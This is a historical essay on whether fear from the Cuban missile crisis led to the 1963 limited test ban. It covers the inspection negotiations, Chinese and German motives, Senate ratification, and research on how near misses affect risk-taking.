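The two sides had also come close to a broader agreement. By the spring of 1960 their negotiators had settled on a ban that left out only small underground tests, which would be subject to a moratorium. Eisenhower, Macmillan and Khrushchev were to decide at a summit in Paris how long the moratorium would last and how many inspections to allow. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 over their territory, and the summit collapsed. That summer the Soviets still offered three inspections a year, while the Americans wanted twenty. The Soviets withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

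On 28 September 1962, while his troops were secretly building launch sites in Cuba, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a private letter on testing (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962). He said he would prefer to ban all tests. To reassure the Americans, he would accept two or three sealed, unstaffed seismic stations on Soviet soil, of a kind British scientists had proposed that month at a Pugwash conference. If the West still refused, he would sign a treaty covering only the air, water and space, provided that nobody tested underground for five years while talks continued. If those talks failed and the Americans resumed underground tests, he would consider himself free to test in the atmosphere.

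The next day Kennedy discussed the letter with two former ambassadors to Moscow, Charles Bohlen and Llewellyn Thompson, and secretly taped the conversation. Naftali, Zelikow and colleagues published a transcript in *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*. Thompson guessed that Khrushchev would settle for a three-year moratorium. Kennedy had been thinking of six months, which his brother had mentioned to Dobrynin, and he did not want even three years of a moratorium that nobody could police. "I don't see much advantage to us in that proposition," he said. He also wondered whether the Soviets were refusing a simple atmospheric ban because they were worse at testing underground.

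Kennedy was more encouraging in his reply of 8 October, writing that they were "within striking distance" of a treaty on the three environments and should try to finish it by 1 January 1963. He would not accept the five-year moratorium, because he could not ask the Senate to approve a treaty that would lapse if the talks on underground tests failed. Negotiators were due to meet again on 12 November.

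Khrushchev was telling visitors much the same thing he told Kennedy. On 1 October he received a delegation from India's Gandhi Peace Foundation. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of the Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and a Gandhi Peace Foundation* (1962) shows him calling an end to tests a great achievement because it would stop the contamination of the atmosphere, even though the arms race would go on. He said the Soviet Union was just finishing its latest series of tests and that there had been enough explosions. He was speaking to peace campaigners and trying to blame the Americans for the deadlock, but he made a similar offer in the private letter, where he had less to gain from posing.

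So both leaders wanted to stop atmospheric tests before the Cuban crisis frightened either of them. They still disagreed about whether a pause in underground tests should accompany the treaty, and for how long. Khrushchev dropped his demand for that pause in July 1963, and either explanation has to account for this change.

### China and Germany

Kennedy hoped that a test ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he told reporters that there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, which he called "the greatest possible danger and hazard". China, which was already working on a bomb, worried him most. His advisers hoped that a treaty would put pressure on the Chinese to stop, or at least isolate them if they refused. They also considered asking Moscow to join in military action against the Chinese programme.

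The worry about the spread of nuclear weapons was older than the crisis. In August 1962 Rusk told Dobrynin that both their countries would be better off if no other country developed nuclear weapons. Some American officials doubted that a treaty would help. In October Ray Cline, a senior CIA official, thought Moscow had little chance of gaining enough leverage to change Chinese plans. In February 1963 analysts at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote that a test ban by itself would not be much of an obstacle to the spread of nuclear weapons, though it might make other measures easier to agree on.

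Khrushchev had his own reasons to care about China, which was formally his ally but was quarrelling with the Soviet Union over the leadership of the communist world. American analysts had suggested as early as 1958 that a test ban would help him resist Chinese requests for nuclear weapons. The missile crisis probably made the quarrel worse, because Chinese leaders attacked him both for sending the missiles to Cuba and for removing them. If China pushed Khrushchev towards the treaty, the crisis may still have contributed, mainly because it embarrassed him rather than because it frightened him.

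The Soviets also feared a West German bomb. They distrusted an American plan for a multilateral force, in which West Germany and other NATO allies would take part in a fleet armed with nuclear missiles. The Americans meant the plan partly to keep the Germans from wanting nuclear weapons of their own, but the Soviets thought it would bring the Germans closer to having them.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that the Cold War in Europe was mainly a dispute about German power. The Soviet Union could accept a West Germany that depended on American protection, but not one that controlled its own nuclear weapons. On his account, Khrushchev put pressure on Berlin from 1958 largely to make the Western powers deal with that danger. By 1963 the outlines of a settlement were in place. West Germany would stay non-nuclear, American troops would remain there, and the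 Soviets would leave West Berlin alone. The test ban was part of this settlement because a West German signature on it would make a German bomb much less likely.

Trachtenberg's argument could also explain why the Berlin ultimatums stopped, which Cohen attributes to fear. If Khrushchev was getting what he wanted on German weapons, he had less need to threaten Berlin.

Some American documents fit this account. In his instructions for the July 1963 talks, Kennedy assumed that Washington would restrain West Germany and other allies while Moscow restrained China, and his envoy could use the multilateral force as a bargaining chip. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, complained bitterly to McNamara that nobody had consulted him about the treaty. But Washington had not abandoned the multilateral force when Khrushchev signed, and his negotiators showed little interest in a separate agreement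 on the spread of nuclear weapons. No document set out the whole bargain, so Trachtenberg has to infer it from what the governments did. His account gives Moscow a strong motive for some agreement of this kind, but that motive alone does not easily explain why Khrushchev dropped his condition about underground tests when he did.

### Two or three inspections, or eight to ten

Khrushchev brought up nuclear testing before the crisis was over. *Scientific Federal Agencies & the United States Negotiation* (2017) quotes his radio message of 27 October, in which he wrote that a deal over Cuba and Turkey could "make it easier to reach agreement on banning nuclear weapons tests". The leaders returned to arms control in their letters over the next few days, but neither side made a new offer for several weeks. When Mikoyan proposed at the end of November to rely on automatic stations instead of staffed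 ones, Rusk told him that instruments alone could not distinguish tests from earthquakes.

The next movement came partly from a misunderstanding. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, met Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, in New York in late October and again on the day after the American elections in November. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, says that at the first meeting he answered "emphatically no" when Kuznetsov asked whether two or three inspections would be enough. At the second he explained how the Americans reached their figures. At one inspection for every five unidentified tremors, the Soviet scientists' count of no more than sixty tremors a year made twelve inspections, and the American scientists' count of up to a hundred made twenty. Better instruments had since reduced the American minimum to around eight to ten.

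The Soviets understood, or said they understood, that Dean would accept two to four inspections. His interpreter, Alexander Akalovsky, confirmed Dean's version, but there was still room for confusion. Kuznetsov reminded Dean that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number, and according to the State Department's summary, Dean suggested that only two of the eight to ten inspections need be in areas without earthquakes. Dean had also caused trouble in July when, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he reportedly said on arriving in Geneva that control stations inside the Soviet Union might be unnecessary. Washington sent him a correction the same day.

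Cousins was now carrying messages as well as campaigning. Pope John XXIII had asked him to speak to Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican. Cousins visited Kennedy in November before leaving, and Kennedy asked him to convince Khrushchev that the president wanted peaceful relations and saw a test ban as a way towards them. In December Cousins spent more than three hours with Khrushchev, who told him that they should move "right away" towards a treaty.

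Five days later, on 19 December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. This is probably the best evidence that the crisis changed Soviet policy on testing, since he had refused all inspections for the previous year. But he was only returning to his 1960 offer, as The Harvard Crimson noted at the time in *Towards a Test Ban*. He also gave Dean's supposed offer as his reason, and if he believed the Americans had come down to his old figure, he could have repeated it without being frightened by the crisis.

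Kennedy came closer to giving fear as a reason. In his reply of 28 December, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963), he wrote that perhaps only those responsible for controlling nuclear weapons "fully realize the awful devastation their use would bring". He welcomed the offer but told Khrushchev that Dean had spoken of eight to ten inspections. According to Wittner, Khrushchev had already persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept two or three, and he felt betrayed.

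American and Soviet negotiators, soon joined by the British, held ten meetings between 14 and 31 January without agreeing on the number of inspections. Kennedy had privately authorised his representative, William Foster, to settle for five. In February the Americans lowered their public demand to seven, but the Soviets would not go above three. On 6 March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add even one more, and that Western scientists who wanted inspections were trying to bring spies into the country. The KGB had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer in Soviet military intelligence who had been working for the Americans and the British, and this probably made Khrushchev more suspicious still.

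These months fit poorly with the view that fear had made both leaders ready to compromise. Less than half a year after the crisis, they could not close the gap between five inspections and three, although both faced powerful critics at home. Conservatives in the Senate already thought Kennedy's terms too weak, and Khrushchev had staked his credibility with his colleagues on the lower number. Even if the two leaders had settled on a number, they would still have had to agree on how the inspections would work.

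Rusk and other officials asked Cousins to go back. Kennedy saw him for eighty minutes on 12 March, and in April Cousins spent six hours with Khrushchev at his country retreat. Khrushchev was angry at first but eventually accepted that the dispute over numbers had been "an honest misunderstanding", and said the next move was Kennedy's. Back in Washington, Cousins urged Kennedy to make a bold appeal for peace, and Theodore Sorensen used a draft by Cousins in writing the American University speech.

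Wittner gives Cousins much of the credit for ending the deadlock, but the American and British governments were also trying to end it through diplomatic channels. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) reproduces a joint letter that Kennedy and Macmillan sent Khrushchev on 15 April, offering to send very senior representatives to Moscow. They admitted that the talks had reached an impasse, and wrote that it should not be impossible to settle the difference between three inspections and seven. They reminded Khrushchev that both of them had written to him in October about new efforts on disarmament, though they did not mention Cuba. Kennedy had written on the day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, so the crisis had at least left Kennedy with a promise of his own to keep. Khrushchev agreed to receive the envoys, and Kennedy announced the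 meeting in his June speech.

### Why Khrushchev accepted a limited treaty

Khrushchev replied in East Berlin on 2 July. He again accused the West of wanting inspections to gather intelligence, then proposed a ban on tests in the air, under water and in space, which would need no inspections. He also asked for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in eastern Europe. American analysts could not tell whether he would insist on both.

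Averell Harriman, a veteran American diplomat, and Lord Hailsham, a British minister, opened talks in Moscow on 15 July and first raised a complete ban, as instructed. Khrushchev refused to allow even the two or three inspections he had offered in December. He compared Western promises not to spy to a cat's promise to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. Carl Kaysen, a member of the American delegation, later recalled another sign that a complete ban was hopeless. When the Americans telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew who were experts on underground tests, none answered.

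The delegations then turned to the Western draft of August 1962. It allowed peaceful nuclear explosions if the signatories agreed, and it let a country withdraw if someone else's test threatened its security. The Americans gave up the first provision in return for the second, which they needed to win Senate approval. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, objected to mentioning nuclear explosions in the withdrawal clause, perhaps because it would have pointed to China. The two sides settled on a right to withdraw over "extraordinary events" that endangered a country's supreme interests. Gromyko pressed for the non-aggression pact for several days, then agreed to leave it out of the treaty. The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July.

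Khrushchev told Harriman and Hailsham that a ban on the three kinds of test would meet the demands of world opinion. This argument was old and had much to do with fallout. Harriman thought that Khrushchev also wanted to show up China as the one country refusing to cooperate on such an emotional subject. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow that same month, attacking Soviet policy. Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador at a reception that the treaty would let Moscow call Beijing to account when China tested its first bomb. In a briefing on 30 July, the CIA listed Khrushchev's likely motives as slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, opposing China, and relaxing tensions in Europe so as to cut defence spending.

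Most of this is American guesswork about Soviet motives, and there is some evidence against the idea that China was one of them. When Harriman hinted at joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, Khrushchev did not respond, and he argued that China would become "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons. He may not have wanted to discuss an ally with the Americans. Still, the quarrel with China fits the timing of his last concession better than fear from the missile crisis does, because the quarrel was getting worse in the summer of 1963, eight months after the crisis.

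There were also military reasons for a ban. Both countries had just finished large series of atmospheric tests, so each gave up less by stopping than it would have in 1961. McNamara had advised Kennedy in July 1962 that an atmospheric ban would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

Historians who have worked through the documents give the crisis some role in the treaty. Burr and Montford think that its dangers increased interest in a treaty on both sides, and the State Department's historians write that it "sounded an alarm" to both leaders. It probably made the issue of testing more urgent for them, and it may explain why Khrushchev was willing to talk about inspections again. But the leaders took the treaty's terms from a draft written two months before the crisis, and the public had wanted an end to fallout for nine years. The crisis also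 held up new proposals during the weeks in which Kennedy had hoped to finish a treaty.

The missile crisis may have mattered most by preventing another confrontation that could have disrupted the test ban talks. The U-2 incident had wrecked the talks in 1960, and the Berlin crisis had ended the testing moratorium in 1961. In September 1962 Kennedy expected another Soviet challenge over Berlin after the November elections. That challenge could easily have ruined the next attempt at a ban, but it never came. If the missile crisis was the reason, it gave the negotiators the quiet months they had lacked before, though it gave them no new ideas.

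### The Senate and the price of military support

The treaty needed the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and Kennedy believed the Joint Chiefs of Staff could defeat it by testifying against it. In April 1963 they had argued that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear weapons only by testing "in all environments". On 9 July their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, was still questioning the value of an atmospheric ban, and Kennedy told him the matter was settled.

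The Joint Chiefs came round on 12 August, a week after the three governments had signed. They thought the Soviets were ahead in very large bombs, and they worried that "euphoria" would make the West less vigilant. But they also expected the treaty to widen the split between Moscow and Beijing. They asked for four safeguards:

- an aggressive programme of underground tests
- continued support for the weapons laboratories
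- readiness to resume atmospheric tests if national security required it
- better means of detecting other countries' tests

The administration agreed. Rusk and Harriman also assured the Joint Chiefs that the treaty would not stop the United States from using nuclear weapons in a war. Kaysen later said that the Chiefs had charged a "high price" for their support. Just keeping ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready for atmospheric tests had cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by 1993, when Congress ended the programme.

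Kennedy also appealed to the public. In a television address on 26 July he said that the treaty would ease tensions, rid the world of fallout from atmospheric tests, help slow the spread of nuclear weapons and make the country safer. He sent senators to Moscow for the signing. Cousins organised a citizens' committee to campaign for ratification and had several television debates with Edward Teller, the physicist who led the scientific opposition.

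The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. By then public opinion strongly favoured it. The missile crisis had renewed people's fear of nuclear war, but the campaign against fallout had been building support for a ban since the 1950s. According to Burr and Montford, McNamara gave Adenauer a different reason to welcome the treaty, telling him that under it the Americans would keep nuclear know-how that Moscow could never acquire.

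## The view that a narrow escape breeds confidence

American leaders may have become readier to take risks if they credited their own judgement for the peaceful end of the crisis. In that case, the restraint of 1963 would need another explanation. The evidence for this view comes partly from how Americans remembered the crisis and partly from psychology experiments about hurricanes and spacecraft.

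### Luck and skill

In *Luck in War*, Joseph Hatfield quotes McNamara saying that the two sides "absolutely lucked out" in the missile crisis. He compares this with a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, a later secretary of defense, that free nations had won the Cold War through resolve and courage, not luck. Rumsfeld was talking about four decades of rivalry and McNamara about two weeks, so both could be right. But a president can show resolve again if that is what ended the missile crisis, whereas he should try never to get into another one if it was luck.

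The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas believes that leaders and scholars have given skill too much of the credit. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, reviews research on the limits of predicting and controlling nuclear crises, and examines three ways people have failed to learn from them. He considers overconfidence a danger in itself, since a leader who thinks he can manage a crisis has less reason to avoid one. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, criticizes scholars for leaving nuclear luck out of their theories when policymakers and officers have long talked about it. He defines luck, roughly, as the cases in which something other than the controls meant to prevent a nuclear explosion prevented it.

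The Wilson Center's *Retrospective Illusions*, an outline of a talk by Pelopidas, lists his evidence that luck mattered in 1962: decision-makers had missing or false information, the weapons were not entirely safe, and presidents could not fully control them. A leader can hardly take credit for preventing an accident he did not know was possible. In *Facing Nuclear War*, Lebow and Pelopidas (2023) also use counterfactuals, which are careful guesses about what would have happened if one event had gone differently. They conclude that the risk of unintended escalation was higher than most people assume.

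Luck and skill are hard to separate in the crisis, and nobody can rerun it to test how much each mattered. Kennedy skilfully reduced the chance that one accident would lead to another when he chose not to bomb the battery that had shot down Major Anderson's plane, but he could only do this for accidents he heard about.

Thomas Schelling, an economist whose ideas about bargaining shaped American nuclear strategy, is an example of a confident scholar. Katzenstein (2025) writes in *The Missiles of 1962* that Schelling was exuberant when the crisis broke, because he expected Khrushchev to be humiliated, and could not understand why Kennedy's circle was so anxious. Soon afterwards Stanley Kubrick, who wanted to make a film about the start of a nuclear war, asked him how one might plausibly begin. Schelling said he could not think of a way. Katzenstein counts 102 uses of "risk" and one of "luck"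 in Schelling's best-known book, *The Strategy of Conflict*.

But Schelling had published that book in 1960, two years before the crisis, and was already confident then. The escape did not cause his confidence, though it also gave him no reason to change his mind.

Pelopidas uses France to show that a nuclear crisis does not automatically frighten the people who live through it. In *Remembering the Cuban Missile Crisis with Humility*, an essay for the European Leadership Network, he contrasts the French with the British and writes that the French barely felt afraid because they were absorbed in a referendum on whether to elect their president directly, held on 28 October, the day the crisis ended. In a 2017 article based on French documents that other scholars had not used, he finds that the crisis did not scare French decision-makers into caution. He thinks other nuclear states are overconfident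 too, but France especially so.

This finding counts against the common assumption that nuclear weapons frighten leaders into being careful. It is weaker evidence against Michael Cohen's theory, which expects restraint only from leaders who think destruction may be days away and who have some control over whether it comes. In October 1962 President Charles de Gaulle had no nuclear force ready for use and could not have started or stopped the war by any decision of his own. The French case also doesn't show that a narrow escape creates confidence, because the people in it never felt they were in danger.

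### The hidden trade

Americans had a more specific reason to misread the crisis. Kennedy kept secret his promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, so it looked as if he had simply stood firm and won.

Schwarz (2013) argues in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* that Kennedy and his aides, by hiding the deal, strengthened a dangerous belief that firmness and step-by-step military threats make foreign policy successful. He relies on Sheldon Stern, a historian who worked at the Kennedy Library for 23 years and was the first scholar to evaluate the ExComm tapes. Stern concludes that Kennedy's administration bore "a substantial share of the responsibility" for the crisis. If Stern is right, the heroic version of the crisis also hid a lesson about prevention, because it left out what the United States had done to make Khrushchev and Castro expect an invasion.

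Kennedy's admirers spread that version quickly. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who had worked in the White House, wrote in 1965 that the president's handling of the crisis had been "so brilliantly controlled, so matchlessly calibrated". Morgan notes that Rusk, McNamara and Bundy did less to polish Kennedy's reputation in their later memoirs, but still claimed a victory.

It is harder to show that the false story changed what anyone did. In the blog post *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux*, the international relations scholar Saideman (2012) grants only that the apparent refusal to compromise "might have been important for a generation or two". American politicians had reasons to fear looking weak long before 1962. Kennedy hid the trade because he expected it to hurt him at home and in NATO, so the preference for toughness must already have been strong.

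### Vietnam

The most serious charge is that confidence from the missile crisis helped lead the United States into the Vietnam War. The military historian Eliot Cohen (not the Michael Cohen of the fear theory) made this charge in his 1980s essay *Why We Should Stop Studying the Cuban Missile Crisis*. In *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2008), the journalist Michael Dobbs accepts most of the charge but disagrees that we should stop studying the crisis.

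Eliot Cohen argued that success in Cuba gave Kennedy's advisers "a tremendous sense of their own competence" and led them to believe that they could handle complicated military confrontations without much advice from the military. In October 1962 they had used the quarantine to signal determination, and Khrushchev had understood the signal. Under President Johnson, some of the same men also used the bombing of North Vietnam as a signal, increasing it in controlled steps to show the North what would come next if it did not give in. Johnson picked some of the targets himself. They wanted to change the enemy's mind rather than defeat him, but the North Vietnamese matched each step with one of their own.

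Dobbs finds support in the 1991 memoirs of Clark Clifford, who succeeded McNamara as secretary of defense. Clifford wrote that the lessons of the missile crisis had deeply influenced the planners of the Vietnam War. They had faced down Moscow, he wrote, and could not believe that a country as small and poor as North Vietnam would stand up to the United States.

Clifford knew these men, which makes him a valuable witness, but he was writing more than twenty years later about a failed policy he had inherited and turned against. Other pressures pushed Johnson towards war. Eisenhower and Kennedy had already committed the United States to South Vietnam, and more than 10,000 American military advisers were there by the end of 1962. Johnson's officials argued from Korea and the appeasement of Hitler at Munich as well as from Cuba, and Johnson feared the political cost of losing a country to communism.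 He might well have gone to war without the missile crisis. The crisis more plausibly influenced how he fought, since using gradual escalation to send signals closely resembles what his advisers thought had worked in 1962.

The secrecy of the trade does not explain the advisers' mistake very well. McNamara, Rusk and Bundy all knew about the Jupiter promise and recommended escalation anyway. George Ball, the under secretary of state, also knew, and he became the leading opponent of the war inside Johnson's government. Johnson did not know. He may have believed that Kennedy had won by toughness alone and felt he had to do the same, but the three advisers' confidence must have had another source. This objection does not apply to Eliot Cohen's argument, which concerns their pride in how they had managed the crisis. He also made it before the promise became public.

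The advisers may also have drawn a sound lesson and misapplied it. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that graduated escalation worked in the missile crisis but was a poor guide to fighting a war that had already begun. Khrushchev could give up his missiles and still have a secure Soviet Union, while North Vietnam's leaders would have had to give up the goal of uniting their country. On this account, overlooking the difference between the two opponents could have misled the advisers even if they had not mistaken luck for skill.

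Kennedy is also difficult to reconcile with this view, because he had been closer to the danger than anyone in Washington and did not obviously become overconfident. A commentator in National Review blames myths about the missile crisis for the "lunacy" of the Vietnam War, yet thinks Kennedy would probably have entered the war less readily than Johnson did, since he had declined to invade Cuba. Nobody can know what Kennedy would have done. But Dobbs traces his caution in October 1962 partly to the Second World War, when he commanded a patrol boat and concluded that "the military always screws up everything", and partly to the Bay of Pigs, which had failed too plainly for him to mistake it for a success.

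Dobbs sees a similar misuse of history before the invasion of Iraq. In a speech in Cincinnati five months before the war, President George W. Bush quoted Kennedy's television address of 22 October 1962 to argue that a country need not wait for an actual attack. He did not mention that Kennedy had resisted advisers who wanted an air strike. This is weaker evidence than Vietnam that anyone learned the wrong lesson from the crisis. As Dobbs writes, Bush was preparing the public for a war, and he would probably have wanted it whatever he thought about Cuba.

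### Dillon and Tinsley's experiments

In a series of experiments, the psychologists Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University, gave one group of people a scenario that included a near miss, gave another group the same scenario without it, and compared their decisions. Historians cannot make that comparison for the missile crisis because they cannot rerun the 1960s without it. Dillon and Tinsley define a near miss more narrowly than most writers on nuclear history do, as an event with a real chance of ending in disaster, which only luck prevents. Because they invent the scenarios, they know that luck was responsible, which nobody can know for certain about Cuba.

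Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, first asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the mission succeeded in one, was saved from a problem by good luck in another, and failed in the third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed.

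In Dillon and Tinsley's next experiment, people controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when a storm was forecast. Such a storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13 per cent of the control group.

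Participants in both groups put the risk of a storm wrecking the rover at 40 per cent, but those who knew about the earlier storms were more comfortable with that risk. Learning that the rover had survived three storms might reasonably have led them to doubt the 40 per cent figure, since a rover facing that risk each time would have only about a 22 per cent chance of surviving all three.

In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found the same pattern in decisions about flooding and storms. In the first of two studies, people who had narrowly avoided flood damage bought less flood insurance than people who had not had a near miss, and some bought none. In the second, people who had escaped an earlier hurricane by chance were less willing to evacuate before the next one, even when the researchers varied the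 stated probability of damage. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that specialists in risk and natural disasters made the same mistake as the general public. This suggests that expertise would not have protected Kennedy's advisers from it.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) then showed in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that the effect depends on how people interpret their escape. People read a resilient near miss as proof that the system held, and a vulnerable near miss as a disaster that almost happened. The researchers tested both in scenarios about evacuating from a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People with a resilient near miss in mind took more risks, and those with a vulnerable one in mind took more precautions than the resilient group.

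In *Close encounters*, Dillon explains this confidence by separating risk into how likely an event is and how bad it would be. She thinks a near miss changes how dangerous a hazard feels but not how likely people think it is. A person who remembers a storm that did no damage pictures the next one as harmless too, but any detail that shows what nearly happened brings the possible damage back to mind. People who escape without visible damage also tend to become more optimistic in general, which makes them less inclined to protect themselves.

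However, reminding people of what nearly happened may not make them more careful. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, points out that people with a "vulnerable" near miss, one that carries such a reminder, took about as many precautions as people who had heard of no near miss. The reminder removed the false comfort but added little caution. If governments behave the same way, a crisis that everyone recognises as a narrow escape might leave them no more careful than before.

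Kennedy and Khrushchev had much stronger reminders than a paragraph on a screen. Each had spent days thinking a war might start, and each knew of at least one dangerous act by his own forces that he had not ordered. The public and most American officials had an account of the crisis in which firmness worked. The same crisis could therefore have been a vulnerable near miss for the two leaders and a resilient one for almost everyone else. That would be consistent with both Kennedy's caution in 1963 and the overconfidence that Eliot Cohen describes. But governments decide in groups, and Dillon writes that researchers still need to find out which interpretation prevails when people with different experiences decide together.

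### Evidence from real hazards

Most of these experiments used hypothetical scenarios, in which a wrong choice cost nothing. Studies of people facing real hazards give mixed results.

Some research supports Dillon and Tinsley's view. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*, a more recent study of how households prepare for ice storms, describes research done after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California. Residents who had come through the earthquake without much damage tended to assume that the aftershocks would not hurt them either. They knew about the hazard, but their experience had made it seem familiar and manageable.

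Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, but the storm struck North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied how the same communities responded when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Dillon recounts that they found no sign that the false alarm had led people to stop taking warnings seriously, and that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions. Dillon's own explanation is that people combine what happened last time with what they know about the current storm.

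A survey of agricultural students in Ireland suggests the opposite. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter* reports on 106 students, about a quarter of the sample, who had had a close call on a farm in the past year. Between 78 and 91 per cent of them rated farm risks as high, depending on the type of risk, and having a close call was associated with a greater sense of danger. Among the 58 who had suffered a severe injury, the figure was 98 per cent for every type of risk, so actual harm seems to have made a stronger and more consistent impression. The survey cannot show that close calls caused the concern, because students on dangerous farms would have both more close calls and more reason to worry. It also measured what students thought about risk, not what they did, and in the rover experiment people knew the risk and still drove into the storm.

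A close call on a farm may differ from a missed hurricane because the person sees the tractor start to tip. Most Americans were afraid for a week in October 1962, but they saw none of the accidents that could have started a war.

### What surviving a crisis should teach

Some increase in confidence is reasonable after a crisis ends peacefully, because a peaceful ending is more likely when the risk of war was low.

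Suppose there are two possible worlds. In the safe one, a crisis like Cuba has a 1 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war. In the dangerous one, the chance is one in three, the lower end of Kennedy's private estimate. Someone who thinks the two worlds equally likely before the crisis then sees it end without war.

A peaceful end to the crisis had a 99 per cent chance in the safe world and about a 67 per cent chance in the dangerous one. Seeing that outcome lowers the probability that the world is dangerous only a little, from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent (0.67 divided by the sum of 0.67 and 0.99). A person who knew nothing else about such crises would have to see eight of them end peacefully before the probability fell below 5 per cent.

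Now suppose investigators search the crisis for signs of a near-launch, meaning evidence that someone almost fired a nuclear weapon. They would find such signs in half of the peacefully ended crises in the dangerous world, but in only 5 per cent of those in the safe world. If they find them, the odds of the dangerous world rise tenfold, which raises its probability from 40 per cent to about 87 per cent. The chance that the next crisis will end in war also changes.

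| What the person knows | Probability of the dangerous world | Chance that the next crisis ends in war |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 17% |
| The crisis ended without war | 40% | 14% |
| It ended without war, and investigators found no signs of a near-launch | 26% | 9% |
| It ended without war, and investigators found signs of a near-launch | 87% | 29% |

The same peaceful ending can justify slightly more confidence or much more fear, depending on what people learn about it. Judging a crisis only by its ending ignores the evidence of how close it came to disaster. Dillon and Tinsley's participants made this mistake when they rated a manager who avoided failure by luck much like one who succeeded.

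The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much more common the signs are in the dangerous world. If investigators found them in a quarter of safe crises instead of 5 per cent, the probability of the dangerous world would rise only to about 57 per cent. People who disagree about the missile crisis often disagree about the size of that difference. One historian may see a stray plane as a sign that war was close, and another as an accident that would happen in any large military operation.

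Real crises also vary in severity, so they cannot be sorted into just two kinds. The engineer Martin Hellman, who wants governments to apply the methods of reactor safety to nuclear deterrence, contrasts them with cooling pumps, which either work or fail. The arithmetic also assumes that the danger stays the same from one crisis to the next. If a near miss frightens leaders into improving their communications or avoiding confrontations, the next crisis may be safer than the last.

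The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weak evidence for the same reason that one peaceful ending is. Katzenstein cites the statistician Nate Silver's estimate that the chance of a large nuclear war is about 0.35 per cent in any year. At that rate, the world would get through eighty years without one about 75 per cent of the time. If the true risk were 1 per cent a year, it would still do so about 45 per cent of the time.

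## How close the crisis came, and what the leaders knew at the time

One or both leaders did not know about some of the worst dangers of October 1962, and a danger cannot have frightened a leader who was unaware of it. The table shows what each leader knew during the crisis and when the public found out.

| Danger | Kennedy | Khrushchev | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Cuba that could reach American cities | Knew | Knew | 22 October 1962 |
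| Loss of Major Anderson's U-2 over Cuba | Knew, but assumed Moscow had ordered it | Knew, and had not ordered it | October 1962 |
| American U-2 astray over the Soviet Union | Knew once it had left | Knew by 28 October | October 1962, with the full route in 2008 |
| Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba | Did not know | Knew | January 1992 |
| Nuclear cruise missiles near the Guantánamo naval base | Did not know | Unclear | 2008 |
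| Near-use of a nuclear torpedo on the submarine B-59 | Did not know | Apparently did not know | 1995, and more widely in 2002 |

### The stray U-2

On 27 October an American U-2 pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, spent an hour and a quarter over the Soviet Union by mistake. His mission, unrelated to Cuba, was to collect air near the North Pole so that the Americans could test it for debris from Soviet nuclear explosions. He had taken off from Alaska at midnight, and the northern lights stopped him from steering by the stars. The National Security Archive (2008), which published documents from Michael Dobbs's research, says he crossed the Soviet border at about noon Washington time. Soviet fighters took off from two bases to shoot him down but could not fly high enough.

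The US Air Force was following Maultsby's route by listening to Soviet air defence radio, but did not tell McNamara or Kennedy while the pilot was still over Soviet territory. McNamara found out at 1.41 p.m. and phoned the president four minutes later. By then Maultsby had run out of fuel and was gliding back to Alaska. Kennedy said there was always somebody who "doesn't get the word".

Two American F-102 fighters had gone up to guide Maultsby home and keep the Soviet fighters away. According to HistoryNet, the F-102s carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert. The Pentagon told the White House at 2 p.m. that American fighters had taken off, but did not mention their weapons in the message as the Archive quotes it.

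Kennedy therefore learned of the danger too late to act on it, but he and McNamara could still draw lessons from it. McNamara recalled a second U-2 that was already on its way to the Pole and cancelled all such flights. Khrushchev complained about the intrusion in his message of 28 October, so both leaders knew that a routine flight could have looked like the start of an attack. As of 2008, the Air Force had still not published its inquiry. Some writers have speculated, without direct evidence, that officers meant to provoke a war.

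### The tactical nuclear weapons

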